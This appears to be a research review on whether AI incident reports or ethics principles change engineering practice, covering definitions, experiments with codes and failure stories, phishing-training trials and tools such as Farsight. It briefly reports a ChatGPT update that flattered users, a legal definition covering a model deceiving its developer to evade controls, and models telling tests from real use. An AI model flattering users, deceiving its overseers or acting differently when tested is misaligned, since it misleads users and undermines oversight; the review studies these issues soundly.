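# Whether Incidents or Principles Change Engineering Practice in AI Teams

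## What counts as an incident, a principle and a change in practice

Companies and research groups that build AI systems get their advice about safety from past failures and from principles. Engineers learn about the failures through incident reports, news stories and companies' analyses of their own mistakes. The principles include codes of ethics, design guidelines and, more recently, policies on when a powerful model is too dangerous to release. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported at least 84 public-private initiatives that had published principles. It is unclear whether failures or principles change how people build, test and ship models, and the answer depends partly on what one counts as a failure, a principle and, above all, a change.

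### Incidents and principles

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or broke a limit its makers had set. For example, a social network's software translated "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested the user who had posted it. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, or did so only slightly. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual for a public archive of AI failures, gives the example of a bank employee who steps in when the victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money.

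A *failure story* explains what happened in a particular incident, why, and what followed. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, launched the database with the post *When AI Systems Fail*, which includes a short failure story about an image recognition system in China that led to a woman being publicly shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. A *postmortem* is an organisation's written analysis of its own incident, usually with a list of *action items*, which are fixes with an owner and a deadline. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about a ChatGPT update that flattered users and fed their anger and doubts, is close to a postmortem, but its fixes have no owners or deadlines. In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2025) compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

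These boundaries are not settled. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A US bill of June 2026 would have the federal standards agency NIST support common definitions, according to the House Science Committee Republicans' summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

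The choice of definition affects which failures are counted. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power is a near miss, but a robot that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually is not, although an engineer might learn as much from it. The EU's definition of a "serious incident", which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* reproduces, covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" also includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the state's bill on the most powerful models. The deception must happen outside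 a test designed to provoke it and materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

A *principle* is a general statement of what a team should value or avoid, such as that an AI system should treat people fairly. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed published sets of principles and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what those words mean and how to act on them. A *guideline* is more specific advice, such as telling readers that a text is a machine translation. An *ethics board* is a group, inside or outside a company, that reviews products against principles; it might advise against a plan to sell face recognition to police forces. A *safety framework* is an AI developer's written policy that ties test results to required safeguards or to a halt. A typical clause would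 require extra protections before the release of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

### Where a change would show

An incident or a principle changes engineering practice only if it changes some part of how a model is made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides that work into six stages. Developers collect and clean the training data. They pre-train a base model on it, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then post-train the model by showing it good answers to imitate and rewarding some of its outputs over others. After that, they combine it with other software, such as a filter for harmful requests, release the product,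 and continue to monitor and update it.

OpenAI has described how it tests a model between training and release. Staff run the candidate model through fixed sets of test questions on topics such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced employees also spend time talking to it, in what they call "vibe checks". After safety evaluations, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares ratings and usage.

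A change could therefore show in the training data, including the reward signals that steer post-training, or in the test suite, as new cases that a model has to handle. It could also show at the release gate, the check a model must pass before it ships. Even a test added in good faith may not change what a team ships, because its results may not block a release. In early 2025, OpenAI's launch-blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

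A change in practice can also show in monitoring and staffing. Monitoring includes what a team measures once people use the product and how quickly it can restore the previous version. On staffing, Mittelstadt pointed out that putting an ethicist on a development team or consulting the people a product affects adds work and expense. A company that pays for this has at least given something up. Outsiders can see very little of these changes. The public knows little about how most advanced models are developed, tested and safeguarded, and least about the models that companies use only internally.

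### Five levels of change

Studies of incidents and principles measure quite different things, often all under the name "impact". It is better to separate these into five levels. One example is a team that builds self-driving cars and reads the story of the woman on the bus.

1. Awareness: the engineers know that a printed face once fooled a camera system.
2. Stated reasons: they mention the case when they explain a design choice.
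3. Decisions: they choose differently because of it, say by ordering a set of test images that show people on posters and vehicles.
4. Changed practice: the images are in the test suite, and every later version of the software has to pass.
5. Fewer repeated failures: cars on the road mistake pictures for people less often.

Success at one level does not establish success at the next. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time before the 2025 update, but this awareness had not changed the release process, which had no test that tracked sycophancy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises a similar but broader concern that some kinds of incident may persist even though established technical practice could avoid them.

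Stated reasons are weak evidence of decisions because people tend to talk about ethics when they know a researcher cares about it, and because they can come up with a reason after making the choice it is supposed to explain. Decisions are in turn weak evidence of a change in practice, since a team that decides to add a test still has to build it and keep it running when the next deadline arrives.

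The last step, from changed practice to fewer failures, is the hardest to demonstrate. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict risk in the world, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap", and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Incident counts can also mislead, because they can rise while the rate of incidents falls. If a chatbot causes 100 incidents in 10 million conversations one year and 150 in 30 million the next, the count rises by half but the rate drops from 10 per million to 5. Few public sources give the number of conversations, which is needed to calculate the rate.

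A drop in failures does not show that incidents or principles changed a team's practice. A team that switches to a better model from its supplier may see fewer failures without having read any incident reports or codes of ethics.

### The case for incidents

The usual argument for learning from incidents starts with aviation. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, credits much of the growing safety of air travel to the industry's shared archive of accidents and incidents. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out, substantially raises the risk of an accident. Because the archive holds both, the industry can learn from events that hurt nobody. McGregor argued that companies kept making the same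 mistakes with AI because it had no such archive.

McGregor argues that even well-meaning developers fail to imagine what can go wrong, and that a searchable archive of incidents would help them anticipate it. A product manager planning a recommendation system for children could find that YouTube Kids once recommended inappropriate content, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. An engineer working on a self-driving car could find the case of the woman on the bus and add it to the safety tests. A link to a real case would also help them persuade colleagues, because a harm that has already happened is much harder to dismiss and could happen again. McGregor hoped the archive would be used in these ways, but he was not reporting observations of managers and engineers at work.

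The comparison with aviation is imperfect. McGregor conceded that aircraft operate in a well-defined setting, whereas AI can be used anywhere. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he reported that the companies best placed to explain AI failures were still not sharing them, largely because lawyers suing them could use a candid record of harm. He says aviation's reporting works because it is blameless. Wei and Heim, who examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, likewise concluded that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people do not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. There are plenty of accounts of AI failures, but journalists wrote many of them and accident investigators wrote very few. A report is also only the first step toward fixing a problem, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)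 calls for clearer links between incident reports and concrete measures to reduce risk.

Even a good archive would not remove hindsight bias. People who know how an event ended overestimate how foreseeable it was, so the cause that looks obvious afterwards may not be the one that matters next time. The lesson drawn from an incident can also be too narrow. McGregor's 2026 essay mentions a recognition system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate, an error that a test suite full of faces on buses would not have caught.

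Vivid cases get more attention than their share of the harm warrants. McGregor acknowledged that the incidents with the most reports are typically more damaging, more sensational, or both. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), discussing OECD work, notes that press attention to AI incidents varies a great deal by theme and over time. This attention gives early warning of harm but doesn't fully measure it. A team that bases its priorities on the news will probably neglect slow or scattered harms, such as a small bias in thousands of loan decisions.

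### The case for principles

A team that learns only from incidents has to wait for one, which is too dangerous for some harms. California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed.

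Rules can take effect before anything has gone wrong. In 2025, without an attack to prompt them, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies may have acted out of fear of bad publicity or regulators, however, rather than because of their written frameworks. Principles also give reviewers a standard to check against. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's internal auditors compare each product with the company's declared principles before release.

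Mittelstadt objects that principles work in medicine for reasons that do not hold in AI. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe them a formal duty of loyalty, while most AI developers work for companies that owe their duties to shareholders. Medicine has spent centuries arguing about what makes a good doctor, but AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable professional culture. Medicine also has review committees, licensing boards and precedents that turn principles into rules for practice, and AI has no proven equivalent. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, whereas in most countries a software engineer expelled from a professional society can keep working.

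The lack of proven methods affects engineering most directly. A principle has to become a norm, and then a requirement. For example, "be fair" might become the norm "error rates should be similar across groups", and then a requirement that sets the maximum difference on a particular test set. Mittelstadt argues that each step needs its own justification, so agreeing that a system should be "fair" doesn't determine what that maximum should be. The review *From What to How* (2019) also describes a large gap between principles and practice, and says that complexity, subjectivity and a lack of standardisation widen it.

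This is an argument against principles on their own. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes that organisations enforced and made part of their culture did. Some of the enforcement he found missing in 2019 has since appeared in legislation. In the version of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. That is a modest sum for these firms, because the rule covers only those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, investigate them and take corrective action.

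Incidents and principles are also hard to separate in medicine, because many of its principles came out of disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. Principles can also help people recognize an incident. OpenAI could call its flattering update a failure partly because its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, although the document had not stopped the launch. To compare incidents and principles fairly, researchers therefore have to ask what prompted a particular change and what made it last, and most study designs can answer that only for the lower of the five levels.

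| Kind of evidence | Highest level it can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with codes or failure stories | Decisions | The choices are usually hypothetical |
| Trials of tools and checklists | Changed practice | Trials are short and seldom follow the product after release |
| Repeated public audits | Fewer repeated failures | They cover only the errors the auditors measure |
| Incident databases | Fewer repeated failures, in principle | Counts depend on press coverage and on how many people use AI |
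| Company postmortems | Changed practice | Outsiders can rarely check the company's account |
| Case studies of ethics boards and safety frameworks | Decisions, sometimes changed practice | There is no matching company without the board or framework |
| Interviews and surveys | Stated reasons | People describe their own conduct |
| Statistics from other industries | Fewer repeated failures | Many things changed at once, and the industry is not AI |

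## Experiments that gave engineers a code of ethics or a failure story

Researchers can test directly whether a code of ethics or a failure story affects engineers' decisions by randomly assigning engineers different texts to read and comparing their choices. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike on average. Few such experiments exist. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found only two controlled experiments among 161 studies of practitioners. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from software engineering in general, and some comes from office workers and telemarketers.

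### A code of ethics against a general statement

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it does. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

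Each participant imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read the same 11 vignettes (short descriptions of an ethical problem) and, for each one, chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

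The problems were fairly realistic. The researchers sorted 82 posts from a programmers' advice forum into six themes, such as collecting user data and being honest with customers, and wrote vignettes for each. They adapted others from an earlier study of business students. After testing 21 vignettes on nine graduate students, they prioritized those that the students disagreed on, because a code can't improve a decision that everyone already gets right.

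McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either students or professionals. Excluding the two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page did not change the result.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected an official inspection and cut pollution only while it lasted. The published results label the two actions only A and B, but A must be building the cheating software, because none of the 19 students who recognised the scandal would have built it, and only 16 students in the whole study chose anything other than B.

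| Group | Would build the cheat | Unsure | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with the code (29) | 17% (5) | 3% (1) | 79% (23) |
| Students without it (34) | 21% (7) | 9% (3) | 71% (24) |
| Professionals with the code (49) | 43% (21) | 2% (1) | 55% (27) |
| Professionals without it (56) | 38% (21) | 5% (3) | 57% (32) |

Students with the code were slightly less willing to cheat, and professionals with the code were slightly more willing. Across both groups, 33% of those with the code and 31% of those without it would have built the software. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points lower with the code to about 16 points higher. This rules out a large benefit on this vignette, but an experiment of this size would probably miss a ten-point reduction, which a company would care about.

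The gap between professionals and students was much larger, with 40% of professionals and 19% of students saying they would write software to deceive a regulator. The two groups were recruited through different channels, so experience may not explain the gap. The professionals' figure is still not reassuring, given that 100 of the 105 also said ethical behaviour is probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

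The experiment also tested only whether the ACM's text adds anything to a general ethical reminder, because the comparison group read an ethical message too. It did not test whether a reminder is better than none. Nobody in the fictional company enforced the code, although the effect of codes depended on enforcement in the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites. McNamara and colleagues cite mixed results from other fields, with six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect.

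Finally, the participants reported what they would do, and they had only two actions to choose from. A real developer could also raise the matter with a manager, delay, or ask a lawyer. The researchers had first tried to ask people about real decisions, but in pilot interviews people either could not recall any or seemed uncomfortable discussing them.

### The students who knew about Volkswagen

After the vignettes, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had chosen to build the cheat, compared with 12 of the 44 (27%) who did not mention it. If recognition and choice were unrelated, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 77 tries (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggested that developers might decide better if they saw how their choices resemble newsworthy ones.

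That hypothesis is reasonable, but the result is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the code but not knowledge of the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow the news about engineering scandals may be more conscientious to begin with. Students also made their choices before reporting what they recognised, so someone who had just agreed to write the cheat had a reason to keep quiet about the scandal. A student who spotted the parallel may also have known which answer the researchers would approve of.

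Mentioning a scandal is also a poor measure of knowing about it. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, although it had cost the company $30 billion by then and had been in the news around the world. Many of the others had presumably heard of it but either did not make the connection or did not write it down. If so, noticing that a case applies may matter more than knowing about it, and an archive of incidents cannot ensure that engineers will notice.

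Another vignette gives a reason for caution, because it shows that people can get an answer right without knowing the story behind it. The vignette resembled a dispute in which an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took code home and then left for a competitor. No participant reported recognising the dispute, yet 94% of students and 84% of professionals chose to stay late at work rather than download data to a personal drive.

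### Failure stories added to design guidelines

Anandayuvaraj (2022), reviewing *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, highlighted the Volkswagen finding, noted the small sample, and suggested that there would be plenty of such stories to use as lessons. In *Incorporating Failure Knowledge into Design Decisions for IoT Systems* (2023), Anandayuvaraj, Thulluri and three colleagues ran an experiment that did assign such stories. They asked 21 computer engineering students to help design a warehouse run by connected robots.

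Seven students went straight to the design questions. Eight first read two guidelines, one of which was to build redundancy into critical systems. Six read the same guidelines, each with a failure story. One story described two plane crashes that killed around 300 people after a single faulty sensor kept triggering a system meant to prevent stalls. The other described hackers who reached a car's driving functions because its internal systems were not properly separated.

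The students then made eight decisions under a budget. For example, they could fit each robot with one infrared obstacle sensor for $10,000 or two for $20,000. Half of the decisions concerned critical parts of the warehouse, where the researchers counted the safer, more expensive option as correct. The other half concerned parts where the extra protection was not worth the money. In pilot runs without a budget, students had bought the most cautious option every time.

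The three groups made similar decisions but gave different reasons for them. Both groups that had read something referred to how critical a component was almost twice as often as the control group, which talked more about cost and performance. The students with stories mentioned safety most often, followed by the control group and then those with guidelines alone. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues suspect that the guidelines narrowed the students' thinking to the rule in front of them.

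One drawback was that students who had read the stories were more likely than students given only guidelines to misjudge how critical a component was. The researchers attributed this to over-caution after reading about catastrophes. Outside the classroom, a team that buys a second sensor where one would do has less money for the places that need it. Students in every group also reasoned from their own anecdotes, sometimes badly. One student in the control group saw no need to separate personal and industrial devices because the university seemed to run everything on one or two connections. If engineers reason from anecdotes anyway, a well-chosen failure story may at least give them a better one to use.

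The experiment compares guidelines alone with guidelines plus stories, so it cannot show whether stories could replace guidelines. It is also far too small to establish that decisions stayed the same. A standard rule of thumb is that an experiment with groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. For the groups of eight and six, that is about 1.5 standard deviations.

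With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 1.5 standard deviations, three times what researchers often call a medium effect. Detecting a medium effect would take about 63 people in each group. For a single decision, even if all six students with stories had chosen correctly, the difference would have been significant only if no more than three of the eight with guidelines had done so. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues call their results conjectures, which seems right. The difference in the groups' reasons is worth studying further, but the similarity of their decisions is very weak evidence for or against an effect.

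### Vivid stories for AI practitioners

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a newer experiment with people who build machine-learning systems. To recruit practitioners who were not already interested in responsible AI (RAI), they advertised a study of model evaluation and used a survey to screen out many of the enthusiasts. Twenty-nine practitioners completed the experiment.

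Each participant filled in part of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment form for a project of their own. The form names a fairness goal, and participants had to say who might be harmed. Everyone did this first without any stories. The researchers then randomly assigned them either plain or vivid stories about what could go wrong, and they repeated the task for a different goal. A language model wrote both kinds of story, at about the same length. In one vivid story, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

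People who read vivid stories spent an average of 16.6 minutes on the second task, up from 5.4 on the first, while those who read plain stories went from 7.5 minutes to 8.3. The vivid stories also led people to name an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3 for the plain ones. Six participants had left the harms section blank the first time, when they had only the form and its fairness goal. The five who then read vivid stories all added harms, and the one who read plain stories added none.

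In a separate check on 15 sample applications, raters using a language model judged all of the vivid stories to be concrete, but fewer than 2% of the plain ones. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing specific cases with general warnings, and the specific cases held people's attention far better.

Real incidents might not have the same effect. Nahar and colleagues' stories were invented to fit each participant's project, whereas an incident database contains true events that mostly involved someone else's product. One participant dismissed a well-known example of bias in predicting reoffending as irrelevant to their work on code generation. The same person called an invented story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", but then conceded that a model could overfit to English. A true story is harder to dismiss as fiction, as McGregor argues, but it is also easier to dismiss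 as another industry's problem. Nobody in this experiment read true stories, so it cannot show which of these matters more.

The task without stories always came first, so practice or fatigue may also have affected the gain from one task to the next, although both groups worked in that order. A researcher sat in on each session while participants thought aloud, which probably made them more diligent than they would be at their desks. The study counted and categorized harms but did not check how likely each one was. Given the over-caution in the warehouse experiment, some of the extra harms may have been false alarms.

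Two months later, the researchers asked 25 participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. All six who had read vivid stories described changes, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had read plain stories described a concrete change. Nahar and colleagues do not draw statistical conclusions from nine replies, and people who had acted on the session were probably more likely to answer. Still, this is the only one of these engineering experiments that included a follow-up after participants returned to work.

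### What people do when an email arrives

Engineers rarely face the same ethical decision often enough for researchers to count their mistakes. But office workers repeatedly have to decide whether to click on links in phishing emails, which impersonate trusted senders to steal passwords or install malicious software. Employers test their staff with fake phishing emails, so researchers can measure what people do rather than what they say.

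Wash and Cooper (2018), in *Who Provides Phishing Training?*, compared advice with stories. They sent four fake phishing emails over six weeks to 1,945 staff at Michigan State University, excluding faculty and IT workers. Anyone who clicked, except those in a control group, saw a training page with either facts and advice or a short account by someone who had fallen for a similar email. The page named either a security expert or a fellow employee as its source. They chose a story and a page of advice that taught the relevant lessons about equally well, so the comparison is fairer than the one in the warehouse experiment.

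Of the 421 people who clicked early enough to face another test, the share who clicked again was as follows.

| Training page | Clicked again |
|---|---|
| Advice from an expert | 18% (14 of 76) |
| No training | 23% (19 of 81) |
| Story from a fellow employee | 24% (21 of 89) |
| Advice from a fellow employee | 25% (22 of 87) |
| Story from an expert | 34% (30 of 88) |

Wash and Cooper concluded that advice works better from experts and stories work better from peers, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .2). Even at face value, the story from a peer did no better than showing people nothing. The experiment also used only one story, a mild one in which the victim had to replace an account and felt embarrassed. *Tell Me A Story*, another phishing experiment, found that both kinds of training beat no training, and that people trained with stories became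 more curious and better at detecting phishing than those trained without them.

Larger trials suggest that the choice between advice and stories may matter less than whether anyone reads the material. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned staff to no training or to one of four kinds. Two kinds gave general tips, much like a guideline, and two explained the warning signs in the email the person had just fallen for, much like a lesson from one's own incident.

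Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, and the gap between trained and untrained staff was tiny across all kinds of material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Failure rates varied far more by email, from 1 or 2% of recipients to about 30%. Rozema and Davis (2025), who also found training ineffective in a different organisation, saw click rates rise from 7% to 15% as the emails became harder to spot. They recommend that organisations expect little from training and stress technical controls, which protect people whether or not they remember the training.

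Ho and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which trained staff did no better than staff who received only a warning about the consequences of failing again. Perhaps the useful part of training is the reminder. That would also fit the ACM experiment, in which both groups had just read that ethics mattered.

Designing a model's safety tests is slower and more deliberate work than deciding whether to click on a link. An engineer who has to read an incident report before a design review will probably spend more than ten seconds on it. But the participants who spent 16 minutes with vivid stories had a researcher beside them, so a company that emails incident reports to its engineers should not expect the same attention.

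### Learning from one's own failures

Most of the stories in these experiments were about other people. In a postmortem, a team has to learn from its own mistake, which may be harder. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies in which 1,674 participants answered questions that had only two possible answers. Eskreis-Winkler's *Oops!* describes one of these studies, in which more than 300 telemarketers answered ten questions about customer service and the researchers then told them whether they had been right or wrong.

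When a question has only two possible answers, people can work out the correct one whether they are told they were right or wrong. Yet people did worse on a later test after being told they were wrong. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach argue that failure threatens people's self-image, so they stop paying attention. According to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth, the disadvantage disappeared when some participants learned from other people's wrong answers instead of their own.

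This is mildly good news for incident databases, which let engineers study mistakes they didn't make, but it is not evidence that failures teach more than successes. *You Think Failure Is Hard?*, a later review, adds a second obstacle, which is that failures provide less direct information. This isn't a problem in a quiz with two answers, because ruling out one leaves the other. But a team that learns its filter missed a harmful request knows only that the filter was inadequate, not which of many possible replacements would work. A failure story is therefore more useful if it includes the fix as well as the harm.

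The basic result has held up fairly well. *Learning from failure*, a set of six preregistered experiments with 1,306 people, replicated it when the feedback criticised the answer rather than the person, and regardless of whether people expected the task to be easy or hard. A further study in the set, which used a rule-based task and brief instruction, found limits to the effect. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated*, point out that research in schools and workplaces has also found that people learn more from failure than from error-free performance.

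People should learn more from a postmortem than from these quizzes, because a team writes it together over days and has to explain the cause. Still, the quizzes give reason to doubt that making a mistake is enough to learn from it. They also support the advice to keep blame out of postmortems, since people who feel accused have more reason to avoid thinking about what went wrong.

### How far up the levels of change the evidence reaches

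The experiments provide little evidence of whether people would otherwise become aware of a code or story, because the researchers put the text in front of them. The phishing trials are the exception, and they suggest that many employees will not read what their employer sends them.

The evidence is strongest for effects on the reasons people give. Students who read failure stories along with guidelines talked more about safety, and AI practitioners who read vivid stories thought of more kinds of harm than those who read plain ones. Both samples were small, but the practitioners' result was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Guidelines alone also affected students' reasons, making them think more about which components were critical.

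These studies provide little evidence that either codes or stories change engineers' decisions. The ACM code made no detectable difference in a reasonably large sample, which is moderately strong evidence against a big effect from merely showing people a code. The evidence on stories consists of a correlation among students who remembered the Volkswagen case and a null result from groups too small to reveal anything but an enormous effect. These results don't justify concluding that stories change engineers' decisions and codes do not.

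The evidence on changed practice consists of nine self-reported replies to a follow-up survey. None of the engineering experiments measured whether failures recurred. Only the phishing trials, which involved office and healthcare staff, counted repeated mistakes. In those trials, training of any kind made little difference.

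## Trials of tools and checklists used during development

One way to avoid the inattention seen in the phishing trials is to show engineers a past failure inside the program they already have open, while the design is still easy to change. A checklist can similarly draw attention to a principle if the team works through it when they would pause anyway. Researchers have studied both kinds of tool with people who build AI systems, but usually in sessions of an hour or two.

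### How Farsight finds related incidents

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) describe a tool for people who build products by writing prompts, the instructions that turn a general language model into, say, an email summariser. They first interviewed ten Google employees who did this. The six without expertise in responsible AI did not usually think about harms while writing prompts. One software engineer admitted avoiding compliance tools, such as checklists, unless they were compulsory.

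Farsight is an add-on to the program in which people write their prompts. It works in three steps.

1. Each time the developer runs a prompt, a language model turns it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Farsight compares this with the embeddings of more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database and labels each report irrelevant, remotely relevant or moderately relevant. A symbol above the prompt shows how many reports are relevant.
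2. Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the headlines of up to 30 related reports. Below them are uses of the product that a language model has suggested, including high-stakes uses and misuse, each with a possible harm.
3. Another click opens a tree diagram that branches from the product to its uses, then to the people affected, then to harms. The developer can edit, delete or add to any branch.

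Wang and colleagues give the example of a teacher building a tool to comment on pupils' essays. The news reports are about AI in education, but mostly about students cheating. The language model's output, that pupils may feel they are not getting personal feedback, is closer to the teacher's project.

The symbol measures how closely a prompt resembles past news, which is only a rough proxy for danger. A harmful product of a kind that has never made the news would trigger little or no warning.

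### What the Google study found

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. They randomly gave each person one of three aids: the full tool, a "Lite" version without the tree diagram, or a document that combined Microsoft's instructions for thinking through harms with a list of 20 types of harm. The document is a fairly typical guideline, so the study is one of the few direct comparisons between guidelines and a tool that uses incidents.

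Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser, without help. They then used their aid to examine a classifier that detects toxic text. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. The change from the first list to the last shows what they had learned from the aid.

| Aid (14 people each) | Average change in number of harms listed |
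|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Guideline document | −0.14 |

Both gains were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues tested each group's change against zero and did not test the groups against each other, but the gap between them is wide. Fatigue may explain some of the gap. Three people listed fewer harms after reading the document, and the researchers suspect that it had tired them. If so, the result is evidence against long documents more than against principles.

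Seven raters, who did not know which aid each person had used, scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not change significantly in any group. But the raters barely agreed with each other, reaching 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. The study therefore can't show whether the extra harms were worth finding or were false alarms, like some of the choices in the warehouse experiment.

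The Farsight trial also can't show how much the incidents contributed, because both versions of the tool displayed news reports next to harms written by a language model. Participants rated the incident panel lower than the other features because the reports did not seem relevant to their prompt or would take too long to read. For the toxicity classifier, the panel often showed a report about bias in sentiment-analysis software. Some people saw immediately that their classifier might have the same bias, while others passed over the report. Having the case available was not enough, as with the Volkswagen scandal in the ACM experiment.

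The study is therefore better evidence for examples that fit the product, like the invented stories of Nahar and colleagues, than for incident archives.

The guideline document did have some effect. At first, most participants started from the ways the software could break. All three aids led more of them to start from who would use the product and for what. The document was slightly better than Farsight Lite at getting people to consider high-stakes uses and people affected indirectly.

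Farsight did not help participants fix the harms they found, and some disliked this. One person felt anxious about misuse that they could do little to stop. Another warned that people have a limited "empathy quota", which a stream of warnings might use up. Some thought of remedies anyway, such as letting people appeal when the classifier removes their posts, and one said they would reconsider whether to continue with the product. Participants made these remarks during a study session and did not have to act on them.

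### A class that read the incident database

*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) examines how reading the database affects people. In a graduate course on the ethics of machine learning, each student read summaries of ten incidents, picked one, and noted who was responsible, who was harmed and how it ended. Teams of four then looked for a recent incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

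Thirty students completed questionnaires before and after the class. Both times, they chose the value that they thought was most urgent to address.

| Most urgent value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

Twelve of the 30 students changed their answer, but the overall shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.22 on one test and 0.34 on another). The study had no control group, so the class discussion could have caused the shift as easily as the database. Two of the researchers also taught the course, which may have made students more willing to report a benefit. Two-thirds said the exercise had increased their motivation to take the course, and nobody reported a decrease.

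The students' shift toward safety and accountability fits the incidents they read about. Of the 31 they picked, 16 concerned safety, and Feffer and colleagues suspect that the many reports of self-driving car accidents made safety seem more urgent. Several students also noticed how few incidents had been resolved, which may explain why accountability became more important to them. If an archive can change people's priorities, it can also pass on the biases of the press coverage behind it. Most students still believed that engineers had a crucial role in preventing harm, but the database had not given them a better idea of how to prevent it.

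### The risks that developers write down

A tool that retrieves incidents is most useful if developers would otherwise overlook the harms in the archive. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps in about 461,000 model cards, the documents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that describe a model's uses and limits. The template for these cards is in effect a very short checklist that nobody enforces. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and most of these sections still contained the template's default text. About 2% of all the cards contained any real information about risks.

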